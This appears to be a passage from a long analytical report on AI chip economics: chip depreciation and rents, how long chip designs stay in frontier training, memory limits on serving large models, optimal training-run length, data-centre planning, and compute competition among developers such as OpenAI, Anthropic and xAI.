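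His other two conditions remain untested. Few owners have tried to sell large numbers of old chips, because renting them out is more profitable. Supply has not outgrown demand either. In October 2026, Dylan Patel and Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis argued that demand was still growing faster (Kantrowitz, *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*).

Burry's estimate is also mostly about chips that are still new. About 70% of the computing power bought from 2023 to 2025 was bought in 2025, and companies have bought much more since. If chips last two to three years, as he assumes, most of those chips would become obsolete in 2027 or later. The H100's record makes such a short life less likely for them, but the H100 reached its third year during an unusual shortage. Many of the five-year contracts signed in 2024 and 2025 will end in 2029 and 2030, when owners will need new customers for far more old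 chips.

A glut would probably show first in short-term rents and last in company accounts.

| Sign | Situation in 2026 | Evidence of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for the newest chips | B300 and GB300 contract rents fell by 10% in November | Rents keep falling towards the cost of owning a new chip |
| One-year rents for H100s | $2.35 an hour in March | Below about $1.50 |
| Unsold capacity | Nebius sold out at the start of the year | Idle chips and shorter contracts |
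| Hopper renewals | Up to twice the original rate | Below the original rate |
| Resale value of a B200 | 158% of the original price | Below its value in the owner's accounts |
| Company accounts | Nebius lengthened its book life | Shorter book lives and charges for early retirement |

The $1.50 threshold comes from Zeoli's figures for an H100. Spread over six years at 70% utilization, $40,000 comes to $1.09 per rented hour, and running the chip costs another 40 cents. Below that total, a company that depreciates the chip over six years reports a loss on it, even before interest. The owner would keep the chip running at such rents, but would find it much harder to borrow money for new ones. The October 2025 low of $1.70 was only slightly above the threshold.

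The first sign of a possible glut came when rents for the newest Blackwell chips were cut in the same month as Nvidia's report on Hopper renewals. That cut and SpaceX's discounts are not enough to show a glut, because rents had risen so much beforehand. But Rubin chips are now arriving in volume, and Nvidia expects its revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter. A fall in Hopper rents while Rubin supply grows would be stronger evidence of a glut.

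Company accounts will be slow to show a change in the value of older chips. Mint reports that the large technology companies don't currently list depreciation separately on their income statements, and that most won't have to until 2028. Until then, outsiders will learn more from the price at which H100s are rented again after a contract expires than from the useful life a company states for its chips.

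## How long a chip stays useful for the largest models

A chip can keep its price even after AI companies stop using it to train frontier models. Rents for H100s rose during 2026, but OpenAI used newer Blackwell chips for GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run up to then. A high rent means someone has profitable work for a chip, but that work can be far smaller than a frontier training run.

### Frontier lifespans

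Epoch AI has measured how long each commercial chip design was used to train frontier models, counting the years from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published. The data cover 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

A chip design may seem to have left frontier use when its owners are only between training runs. Epoch AI therefore excluded any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, which left twelve designs. For Nvidia's V100 and later chips, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design lasted seven months or less.

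| Designs | Number | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6–4.5 years |
| V100 and newer, including smaller notable models | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3–6.5 years |

The 3.9-year median is the most relevant to current chips. Before the V100, developers spread their work over many designs, and each design was used to train only 2.1 frontier models on average, compared with 9.3 for newer designs. The last row has a lower median because it includes chips that few developers used. Its upper end of 6.5 years shows that a chip can keep training smaller models long after developers stop using it for frontier models.

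The median slightly overstates how long developers used the chips, because they often publish a model weeks or months after training it. The method could also make the median too low, because an old design might still return for another frontier run and excluding designs still in use tends to remove long-lived ones.

Epoch AI also could not identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models. It concluded that 15 of these could not affect the results, which leaves nine uncertain cases, about 10% of the 88. It does not explain how the 88 models relate to the 149 in its main analysis. Epoch AI expects any effect from the missing data to be small, but the median is based on only five modern designs, so it depends heavily on each one.

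Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a run 3.9 years after a chip's release is roughly 500 times as large as a run at the time of release. Developers can keep up for a while by using more of the same chips. Inflection AI trained a frontier model on 5,000 H100s in 2023, and xAI used 100,000 for Grok-3 in early 2025, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs.

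Adding more old chips eventually becomes impractical. To match the peak 8-bit speed of 100,000 GB200s, a developer would need about 250,000 H100s. The H100s would draw more than 360 megawatts, compared with about 210 for the GB200s, and the developer would have to connect two and a half times as many chips.

### Why newer systems allow larger models

A model has to fit in the memory of a few closely linked chips to produce text at an acceptable speed. If it is too large for one scale-up system, an operator can divide its layers among several systems and pass each request through them in turn, an arrangement called a pipeline. Each extra system adds memory but also delay, because it has to read its part of the model before the request can move on.

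A rough calculation shows how large a model each kind of system can serve. Suppose half of the memory holds the model's parameters and the other half holds users' conversations. Let t be the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once. In a pipeline of N systems, a request waits t/2 at each system for the parameters. It also waits for the conversations in the group being processed, which are 1/N of those stored there and take t/2N to read. The total delay is

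N × (t/2 + t/2N) = (N + 1) × t/2

The target is 80 tokens per second for each user. If a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, each pass can produce about three tokens. A pass can then take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds, so N + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by t.

A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, so half of a system's memory can hold as many parameters as the whole system has bytes. The maximum number of parameters in a model is therefore N times the system's memory in bytes.

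A GB200 reads its 186 gigabytes of memory in about 23 milliseconds. A pass through two racks takes 35 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but a pass through three takes 47, which is too slow. Two racks have about 27 terabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter, the largest model they can hold has about 27 trillion parameters.

| Scale-up system | Total memory (TB) | Time to read a chip's memory (ms) | Systems in the pipeline | Ceiling (trillion parameters) |
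|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 | 24 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 8 H200s | 1.1 | 29 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 8 B200s | 1.5 | 24 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 72 GB200s | 13.4 | 23 | 2 | 27 |
| 72 GB300s | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| 72 Rubins | 20.7 | 15 | 4 | 83 |

The ceiling depends more on the number of linked chips than on the speed of each one. It is about nine times as high for the 72-chip GB200 rack as for the eight-chip B200 server, although the two chips have nearly the same processor and memory. Rubin's further gain comes from faster memory, which allows a longer pipeline. Four Rubin racks only just meet the target with memory running at 19.2 terabytes per second, and would have had some time to spare at the 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia first announced.

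The ceilings for the H200 and GB300 are lower because of the rule that parameters fill exactly half the memory. An operator could leave some of a GB300's memory empty and serve the same model as on a GB200. In SemiAnalysis' tests of a large DeepSeek model, the extra memory made room for a configuration that did not fit on GB200s and gave up to 2.31 times the performance per dollar at medium speeds.

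The ceilings are also optimistic because they ignore the time for arithmetic and for sending data between chips, so the real speed might be closer to 60 tokens per second. If the model needs 8 bits per parameter, the ceilings fall by half. A developer also needs enough racks to serve all its users, and getting them can take a year or more after the first shipments. The Kyber rack would raise the ceilings again, so its reported delay matters most to developers planning very large models on Nvidia chips.

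### How large frontier models want to be

These ceilings affect the frontier only if developers want models that large. Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the model into sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for each token. The active parameters determine most of the arithmetic, but all the parameters must be in memory.

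Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Extrapolating from Meta's Llama 3 experiments and research on mixture-of-experts models suggests that training on 120 tokens per active parameter makes the best use of computing power. At that ratio, the number of operations needed is about 720 times the square of the number of active parameters. The table assumes that models have eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and its first two computation estimates come from *Compute-intensive models*.

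| Training run | Operations | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 800 billion | 6.4 trillion |
| Three months on 100,000 GB200s at 40% of peak 8-bit speed | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 trillion | 12 trillion |

The model sizes given here would make the best use of the training computation, and the actual models may differ. The computation used to train GPT-4 would suit a model close to the size limit for H100 servers, while Grok-3's would suit one about five times larger than that limit. The 12-trillion-parameter model would fit on a single GB200 rack at 4 bits, but an operator would have to chain 19 H100 servers to hold it, which would limit each user to about 12 tokens per second.

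The assumed ratio is open to dispute. Some research suggests that very large training runs should use more text per parameter, which would make the best models smaller. But doubling the ratio only reduces the model from 12 trillion to about 8 trillion parameters, which is still six times the H100 ceiling. Developers can also choose a different proportion of active parameters, although a smaller model with more active parameters costs more to run per token.

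A more serious objection is that operators can do better than a simple pipeline. DeepSeek described running V3 on groups of 320 GPUs in 40 servers to generate text. The model's experts are spread across the servers, which read their parts at the same time. This adds memory without making requests wait at one server after another, so the calculation's limit of two H100 servers is not a physical limit.

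However, this method sends much more data between servers. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* explains that each GPU's bandwidth falls from 900 gigabytes per second to 50 once the experts are spread over more than one eight-GPU server. In its tests, a GB200 produced up to 4.4 times as much text as a B200 when each user received 125 tokens per second. The ceilings are therefore best understood as the model sizes above which serving becomes slow or expensive.

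They also apply mainly to developers that depend on Nvidia. Amazon's Trainium2 was already available in scale-up systems with about six terabytes of memory, and Google's TPU v6e in systems with about eight, so Anthropic and Google could serve models of several trillion parameters before GB200 racks were plentiful. The new racks made a larger difference for OpenAI. In Microsoft's announcement of its first large GB300 cluster, Nvidia's Ian Buck said the cluster would let OpenAI "serve multitrillion-parameter models".

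Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, does not have the same speed limit because no user is waiting for an answer. A developer can spread the model over thousands of chips and process many pieces of text at once. An H100 cluster can therefore train a model that is too large for it to serve well.

Links between chips still affect the cost of pretraining. NVIDIA argues that mixture-of-experts models need large scale-up systems for training too, since each layer sends tokens to experts on other GPUs and collects the results. It pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s at 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU, about a third of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. That is a good result for a large model, but it does not show how much the 72-chip racks contributed.

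### From first shipments to the first frontier model

New chips are rarely ready for a frontier training run when they first ship. Developers first need software that uses them efficiently, racks that run reliably and a large enough cluster.

Reliability is especially important because the chips in a training run work in step, and one failure can stop them all. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 H100s, stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. With the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A rack may be too unreliable for such a run even if it is reliable enough to serve customers, because a fault during serving affects only some requests.

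In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that no developer had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. Developers were completing frontier-scale runs only on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. The copper connections between the GB200 chips remained unreliable even after extensive testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Patel and Nishball considered the delay only slightly longer than for earlier generations and expected considerable improvement by the end of the year.

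It also took time for software to make good use of Hopper chips. On a standard test with 128 H100s, better software increased training speed with 16-bit numbers by 57% during 2024, from 34% to 54% of the chips' peak speed. Training speed with 8-bit numbers increased by 34%, to 39.5% of peak.

A new chip therefore has to compete with an old one whose software has already improved. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 cost 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. Its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times as high, so it would need to reach about 25% of that peak to do as much work per dollar as an H100 running at 39.5% of its own. Frequent failures could easily cancel the GB200's advantage while its software was new.

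The table shows the first frontier models with known training hardware.

| Generation | Start of large deliveries | Early frontier models | Time since large deliveries began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | January to May 2023 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 6 to 10 months |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 14 to 18 months |
| Blackwell | Around December 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (partly on Hopper) | About 12 months |
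| | | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 14 months |
| | | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | About 16 months |
| Rubin | August 2026 | None known by early December 2026 | – |

Hopper's figure is a range because Patel and Nishball imply two dates for the start of its mass deployment. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI debuts new flagship Inflection-2 LLM trained on 5,000 H100 chips* (2023) reports that Inflection AI, then a start-up developing a chatbot, announced Inflection-2 on 22 November 2023. The company was already using more than 3,500 H100s in June, according to its *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023).

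Training Inflection-2 took about 10²⁵ operations, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2*. That made it one of the largest models at the time, but GPT-4, which OpenAI had probably trained on A100s, took about twice as many. Llama 3.1 was the first model known to have been trained on H100s with more computation than GPT-4. By that stricter standard, Hopper took about as long as Blackwell.

NVIDIA reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on both Hopper and GB200 (Blackwell) systems, and GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200s. Neither release clearly shows when a frontier model was first trained from scratch on Blackwell, since a new release may be an existing model with further training. The evidence is better for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called "a new pre-train" in April 2026, as quoted in *GPT 6*, a web page that collects reports about OpenAI's models. NVIDIA says GPT-5.5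 came from the first cluster of 100,000 GB200s.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that its training was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. So the model from Blackwell's largest known training run came out after Nvidia had begun shipping Blackwell's successor.

Rubin has started with smaller jobs. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Rubin rack was running OpenAI workloads in Nvidia's laboratory. The Russian article *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was the first company to run production work on CoreWeave's Rubin racks, using them for inference and reinforcement learning. When Oracle made Rubin generally available in late October,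 Nvidia quoted an OpenAI engineer who expected it to speed up model training.

The first standard training tests on Rubin appeared on 16 November. Nvidia's Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. This gain is well below the 3.5-fold increase over Blackwell that Nvidia advertised, although better software should improve Rubin's results. If the twofold gain applies per chip, then at Ibarra and colleagues' estimated costs, a dollar buys about a third more training on Rubin than on a GB300.

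If Rubin takes as long as Blackwell did, the first frontier model trained on it will appear between August and December 2027. It could come sooner, because Rubin reuses much of Blackwell's rack and software, and the large clouds installed Rubin more quickly than Blackwell. However, few developers will have 100,000 Rubin chips in one place during the first months.

Epoch AI's study measures a chip's lifespan from its release, so this lag shortens the chip's useful period. A chip with a 3.9-year lifespan that takes a year to produce its first frontier model has less than three years left at the frontier. A company that buys the chip late in its production has even less time.

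### What older chips do next

Chips that leave frontier training usually move to smaller jobs at the same company. Meta built a cluster of 16,000 A100s for research and later added clusters of 24,576 H100s each. In March 2024, Meta said it was still using the A100s to develop its Llama language models and models for image recognition, speech and image generation (Meta, 2024).

Older chips are well suited to experiments. Developers test many ideas on small models before choosing a design for a large run, and most of these tests need far fewer chips. The software for older chips is also mature, so researchers lose less time to faults. The main exceptions are experiments that depend on a new chip's features. For example, an H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic mode, so researchers cannot use it to measure how fast 4-bit training would run on Blackwell or Rubin.

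Reinforcement learning is a less straightforward use for older chips. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing power, and older chips can do it while newer ones update the model. But if generation is slow, the developer can make fewer updates in the same time. Developers can partly compensate by collecting more attempts for each update.

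The memory ceilings also apply to reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate text. H100s can produce attempts for a model of a few hundred billion parameters, but they are poorly suited to one with 12 trillion. When new chips first arrive, they may also be more useful for reinforcement learning than for serving customers, since a developer can train a model on a few racks before it has enough racks to serve every user. Cognition's early use of Rubin fits this pattern. CoreWeave reported that Rubin had 3.8 times the throughput per GPU of a GB200 in its reinforcement-learning work.

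Inference for small and medium-sized models is probably the safest long-term use for an older chip. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 gigabytes, roughly half the memory of an eight-H100 server. That leaves memory for conversations, and one server can run the model without links to others. Suitable work includes chat requests with short texts, document sorting and other tasks that can wait a few seconds.

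Older chips are less suited to long tasks for AI agents, because each task fills a lot of memory with stored text. A company would need about eight H200s to match one GB300 for this work.

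## When to buy chips, build data centres and start a training run

A developer planning a large training run can start on the chips available now or wait for faster ones. Waiting shortens the run but delays its start, so the developer finishes sooner by waiting only if the run would otherwise take a long time.

### When waiting shortens a run

Suppose a run would take L months on today's chips, and chips k times as fast will be available in w months. A developer that waits will finish after w + L/k months. This is sooner than L months only if

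L > wk/(k − 1)

The relevant speed is that of the whole cluster a given budget can buy, so a higher price per chip reduces k.

| Wait (months) | Gain in speed | Waiting pays for runs longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 12 months |
| 12 | 3.5 times (Rubin's advertised training gain) | 17 months |
| 20 (from Blackwell to Rubin) | 3.5 times | 28 months |
| 20 | 1.8 times (Rubin's gain over the GB200 per dollar) | 45 months |

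Frontier runs are much shorter than any of these. According to Epoch AI, the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach 8.6 months around May 2027 if the trend continues. The same trend implies about 7.5 months at the end of 2026. The estimate is rough because it comes from 38 models and developers often don't disclose how long training took.

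The rule also gives the longest wait worth accepting, L(1 − 1/k), which is a little over three months for a 7.5-month run and a gain of 1.8 times per dollar. The wait lasts until the developer has a reliable cluster, which happens later than the supplier's first shipments. The first frontier models trained on Blackwell came out about a year after large deliveries began, so few developers could have gained by delaying a run for it.

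The idea is older than the current AI boom. In 1999, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a researcher should go to the beach instead of starting a calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. Under that assumption, a wait of w months gives k = 2^(w/18), and the rule above becomes

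L > w/(1 − 2^(−w/18))

As the wait gets shorter, the right-hand side falls towards 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, but never below it. Any calculation that takes less than 26 months on today's machines should therefore start immediately. For a longer one, the best wait is 26 × ln(L/26) months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months today, for example, should start after a year. It then takes 26 months on the new machine and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

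### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They asked when a developer with a fixed budget should buy chips and start training to get the most computation done by a deadline T. If price-performance grows continuously at a rate g, a run that starts at time S gets

computation = budget × H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

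where H₀ is today's price-performance. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best length for the run is 1/g.

The price-performance of the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 improved by an average of 49% a year. At that rate, if a training run must end by a fixed date, waiting a month to start it gives the developer chips that are about 3.3% better for the money but one less month to use them. The wait is worthwhile only if the run would otherwise last more than 30 months, because a month is then less than 3.3% of its length. The best length is therefore 30 months.

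Developers can gain from waiting because chips improve, researchers find algorithms that achieve the same result with less computation, and budgets grow. If a developer has to fix its algorithms and budget when the run starts, the three growth rates add up and the best length for a run is much shorter. The last column below assumes that each year chips improve by 49%, algorithmic efficiency triples and spending grows by 70%. Each g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so the three rates are 0.40, 1.10 and 0.53.

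| What improves during the wait | Best length, 2022 inputs | Best length, recent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips and spending | 9.1 months | 13 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8 months |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 6.5 months | 6 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 7 months |

The last row matters because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue on a larger cluster. It has no reason to wait for a bigger budget before starting, since it can add chips as the money comes in. The best run is still much shorter than 2.5 years, because changing the basic training method halfway is harder than adding chips.

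Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the best length for a training run, and its rate is also the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's own range is twofold to sixfold. If chips improve by 49% a year, the best length is 11 months with a twofold algorithmic gain and five and a half months with a sixfold gain.

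Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit on training runs is based on a threefold annual gain from algorithms and a slower gain of 35% a year from chips. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, but it would have grown only about 3.6-fold without the 1.4-fold annual growth in training time. If runs stop getting longer at around 8.6 months, developers will have to build larger clusters, and so buy chips faster, to keep up the fivefold rate.

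Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition discourages very long runs even when a developer has no deadline. Many developers start runs at different times, and the largest new model in any quarter will tend to come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. Those that trained for much longer will have used outdated methods and chips. This makes 1/g a reasonable upper limit on run length even if nobody calculates it. Uncertainty and hardware failures are further reasons to keep runs short.

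If rents fall steadily and chips are plentiful, a developer that rents chips should wait until shortly before its deadline and then rent a very large number for a few weeks. But a frontier run needs too much of the available capacity for this to work, and H100 rents rose in 2026. Developers with five-year rental contracts are in much the same position as owners, because they pay for the chips whether or not they use them.

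### Buildings take longer than a chip cycle

A company that buys chips also needs a data centre to put them in, and a large one takes longer to build than a supplier takes to release its next chip. Epoch AI estimated the lead times below. The last column assumes that Nvidia continues to launch a new chip in volume every eight or nine months.

| Step | Lead time | Nvidia launches in that time |
|---|---|---|
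| Buying chips | About 6 months | 0–1 |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | 1–3 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | 3–4 |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | 5–7 |

Some projects are faster. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, and Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* puts the time from the start of construction to the first AI workloads at less than a year. But lead times generally grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power, so the largest projects have to plan furthest ahead.

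A data centre's owner can order chips about six months before the hall opens, so it doesn't have to choose them when construction starts. But it has to decide on the power supply and cooling much earlier, and these determine which racks will fit.

Leaving a data centre empty until chips arrive also costs much less than storing chips until a data centre is ready. Using the earlier figures for IREN, the annual capital cost per megawatt is about $1.9 million for an empty building, compared with $7.5 million for the GB300s that would fill it. Stored chips also lose value as newer models come out. A company that expects frequent new chips should therefore secure sites and electricity early and order the chips late.

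### Microsoft's pause

In the second half of 2024, Microsoft gave up some sites it had planned to lease. In the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive about the decision. Nadella said, "I didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation." He explained that Nvidia had started to replace its chips faster, while Microsoft would have had to depreciate a single generation over four or five years. Later racks would also need very different power and cooling. He preferred to add some capacity with each generation, so that Microsoft would have a balanced mix after five years.

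Suppose a company can either spend its whole chip budget at the start of 2027 or spend half then and the other half at the start of 2028. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, splitting the purchase provides about 10% more computing in total by the end of 2031, though only half as much in 2027. But if the rent for a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, the company would earn about the same under either plan. Spreading purchases is therefore a modest advantage at best, unless the later chips are unusually good or buying early would leave the company with unsuitable buildings.

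The risk that data centres won't suit newer chips has so far been smaller than Nadella expected. He said Vera Rubin would make data centres look very different, but Rubin reuses the Blackwell rack design. The bigger change was to come with Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack, which SemiAnalysis now expects in 2028.

Nadella also had reasons for the pause that were unrelated to chip generations. He wanted data centres in more countries, partly because of rules on where companies may store data, and he did not want Microsoft to depend on one very large customer. It is therefore unclear how much of the pause was due to Nvidia's faster releases. Semafor reports that Nadella's decision not to build everything OpenAI needed led OpenAI to turn to Oracle.

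The pause slowed Microsoft's growth. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over some of the sites. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5. It also expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size, to overtake Microsoft by the end of 2027. By the time of the interview, Microsoft was renting capacity from IREN, Nebius and Lambda. Nadella saw nothing wrong with renting to serve known demand, but Microsoft was paying other companies for capacity it could have built itself.

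### OpenAI and the Abilene expansion

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to add about 600 megawatts to their 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that the extra power would not have been available for at least a year, and that OpenAI planned to buy Rubin chips for a different site instead of more Blackwells for Abilene. Some reports presented the decision as new chips making a data centre obsolete before it was built.

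Other accounts give more weight to different causes. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* adds that winter weather had disrupted the liquid cooling and shut down several buildings for days. Sachin Katti, who is in charge of expanding OpenAI's computing capacity, confirmed only that the company had considered the expansion and "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations" (quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*). Oracle called the reports false, but its statement covered the existing campus and a wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement, not the expansion lease.

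The delay in the power supply is a better explanation for OpenAI leaving the Abilene site than a preference for Rubin chips, though OpenAI probably did prefer them. With power arriving in 2027, the new buildings could have opened with Rubins, which fit the same kind of rack as Blackwells, but OpenAI could install the same chips sooner elsewhere. New chips made the delay worse because any Blackwells ordered for Abilene would have been a generation behind by the time they were installed.

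Although the site was too late for OpenAI, other companies quickly showed interest in it. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia paid the site's developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit and approached Meta about taking the lease, partly to keep AMD's chips out.

### The cost of waiting during a shortage

When chips are scarce, a buyer that waits for better ones can lose more in income or use of computing power than it saves. For example, an owner of a data hall that already has power could buy GB300s now for $29 million per megawatt or wait a year. If price-performance improves by 49% in that year, the same computing power will then cost about $19.5 million.

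| | Per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Saved on the purchase price | $9.5 million |
| Saved on a year's interest at 9% | $2.6 million |
| Value of chips that last a year longer into the future | About $4 million |
| **Total gain from waiting** | **About $16 million** |
| Income lost, at IREN's five-year contract rate | About $20 million |
| Income lost, at the rate for short contracts | About $38 million |

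The income figures are net of electricity and repairs. At late-2026 prices, waiting loses a little money even at the lower rate. If price-performance doubled over the year, the gain from waiting would rise to about $20 million, matching the income from the five-year contract but not from short ones. A fall in rents would make waiting more attractive, so the best time to postpone purchases is when buyers and sellers expect a glut.

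The calculation assumes that the owner can buy as many chips as it wants a year later. During a shortage, an owner that delays may lose its place in the queue and have to wait longer than planned. A developer that is short of compute, such as Anthropic, can also lose customers to competitors while it waits, and they may not come back when the new chips arrive.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the model's trained parameters) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), so the delay was unrelated to chips. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will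 extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders cannot check the original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock-market filing. A false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

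Starting the run six weeks late would delay the model by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's computing power keeps growing. The company's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. If its computing power grows at the same rate, it will have 4^(6/52) = 1.17 times as much after six weeks, or about 17% more. If the run would have taken six months on the computing power available in November, it would take about 5.1 months with 17% more, and the model would be ready about two weeks late.

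That estimate assumes that a run has to use the same cluster from start to finish. If Anthropic could have added new chips during the run, a run started earlier would have benefited from them too, and the delay would have set the company back by a little under four weeks. Either way, the company can use the chips for research and customers in the meantime.

Better algorithms could make up the remaining time. At a threefold yearly gain, six weeks of research reduce the computation needed for a given result by about 12%. Together with 17% more computing power, this would let any run planned for longer than about five and a half months reach the same result no later than if it had started in November. This assumes that the November run would have kept the same cluster and algorithms throughout. A more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, led to a similar conclusion.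 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continues, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

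## How fast turnover can help challengers catch up

A developer can enter the race years late and still build a competitive stock of chips, because every large company gets most of its computing power from recent purchases. A late entrant can also use new kinds of chips that its rivals have not reserved, and train models that only the leaders could afford a year or two earlier. xAI relied mainly on recent purchases and Anthropic on new kinds of chips, with very different results.

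### xAI's late start

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI the best-known AI developer. By the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two sites in Memphis, more than OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI was still far ahead, but xAI's late start explains only a small part of the gap.

| H100-equivalents | xAI | OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | At least 100,000 | About 400,000 | At most 300,000 |
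| Added during 2025 | At most 450,000 | About 1.3 million | At least 850,000 |
| End of 2025 | 550,000 | 1.7 million | 1.15 million |

xAI's figure for the start of 2025 is the number of H100s it used to train Grok-3. About three-quarters of the final difference arose during 2025, when OpenAI added roughly three times as much computing power as xAI. Even if OpenAI had only 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, the low end of the estimate, most of the difference would still date from 2025. A company that started the year with no chips at all could have reached about three-quarters of OpenAI's level by matching what OpenAI added.

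Few companies could afford that. At 2025 prices, GB200s equivalent to 1.3 million H100s cost about $19 billion, not counting servers and buildings. xAI and the social network X, which had merged, reported an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. A newcomer can skip the leaders' early spending, but it needs investors to pay for the latest hardware before it has much income.

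### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI three months earlier, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site's capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts. The deal also included part of Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

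The price was $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. That was close to the market rate for a B200, even though Colossus 1 also contains many older Hopper chips.

SpaceX had spare chips, and Anthropic had too few. xAI used less than half of Colossus' capacity in 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic used the new capacity for its paying subscribers.

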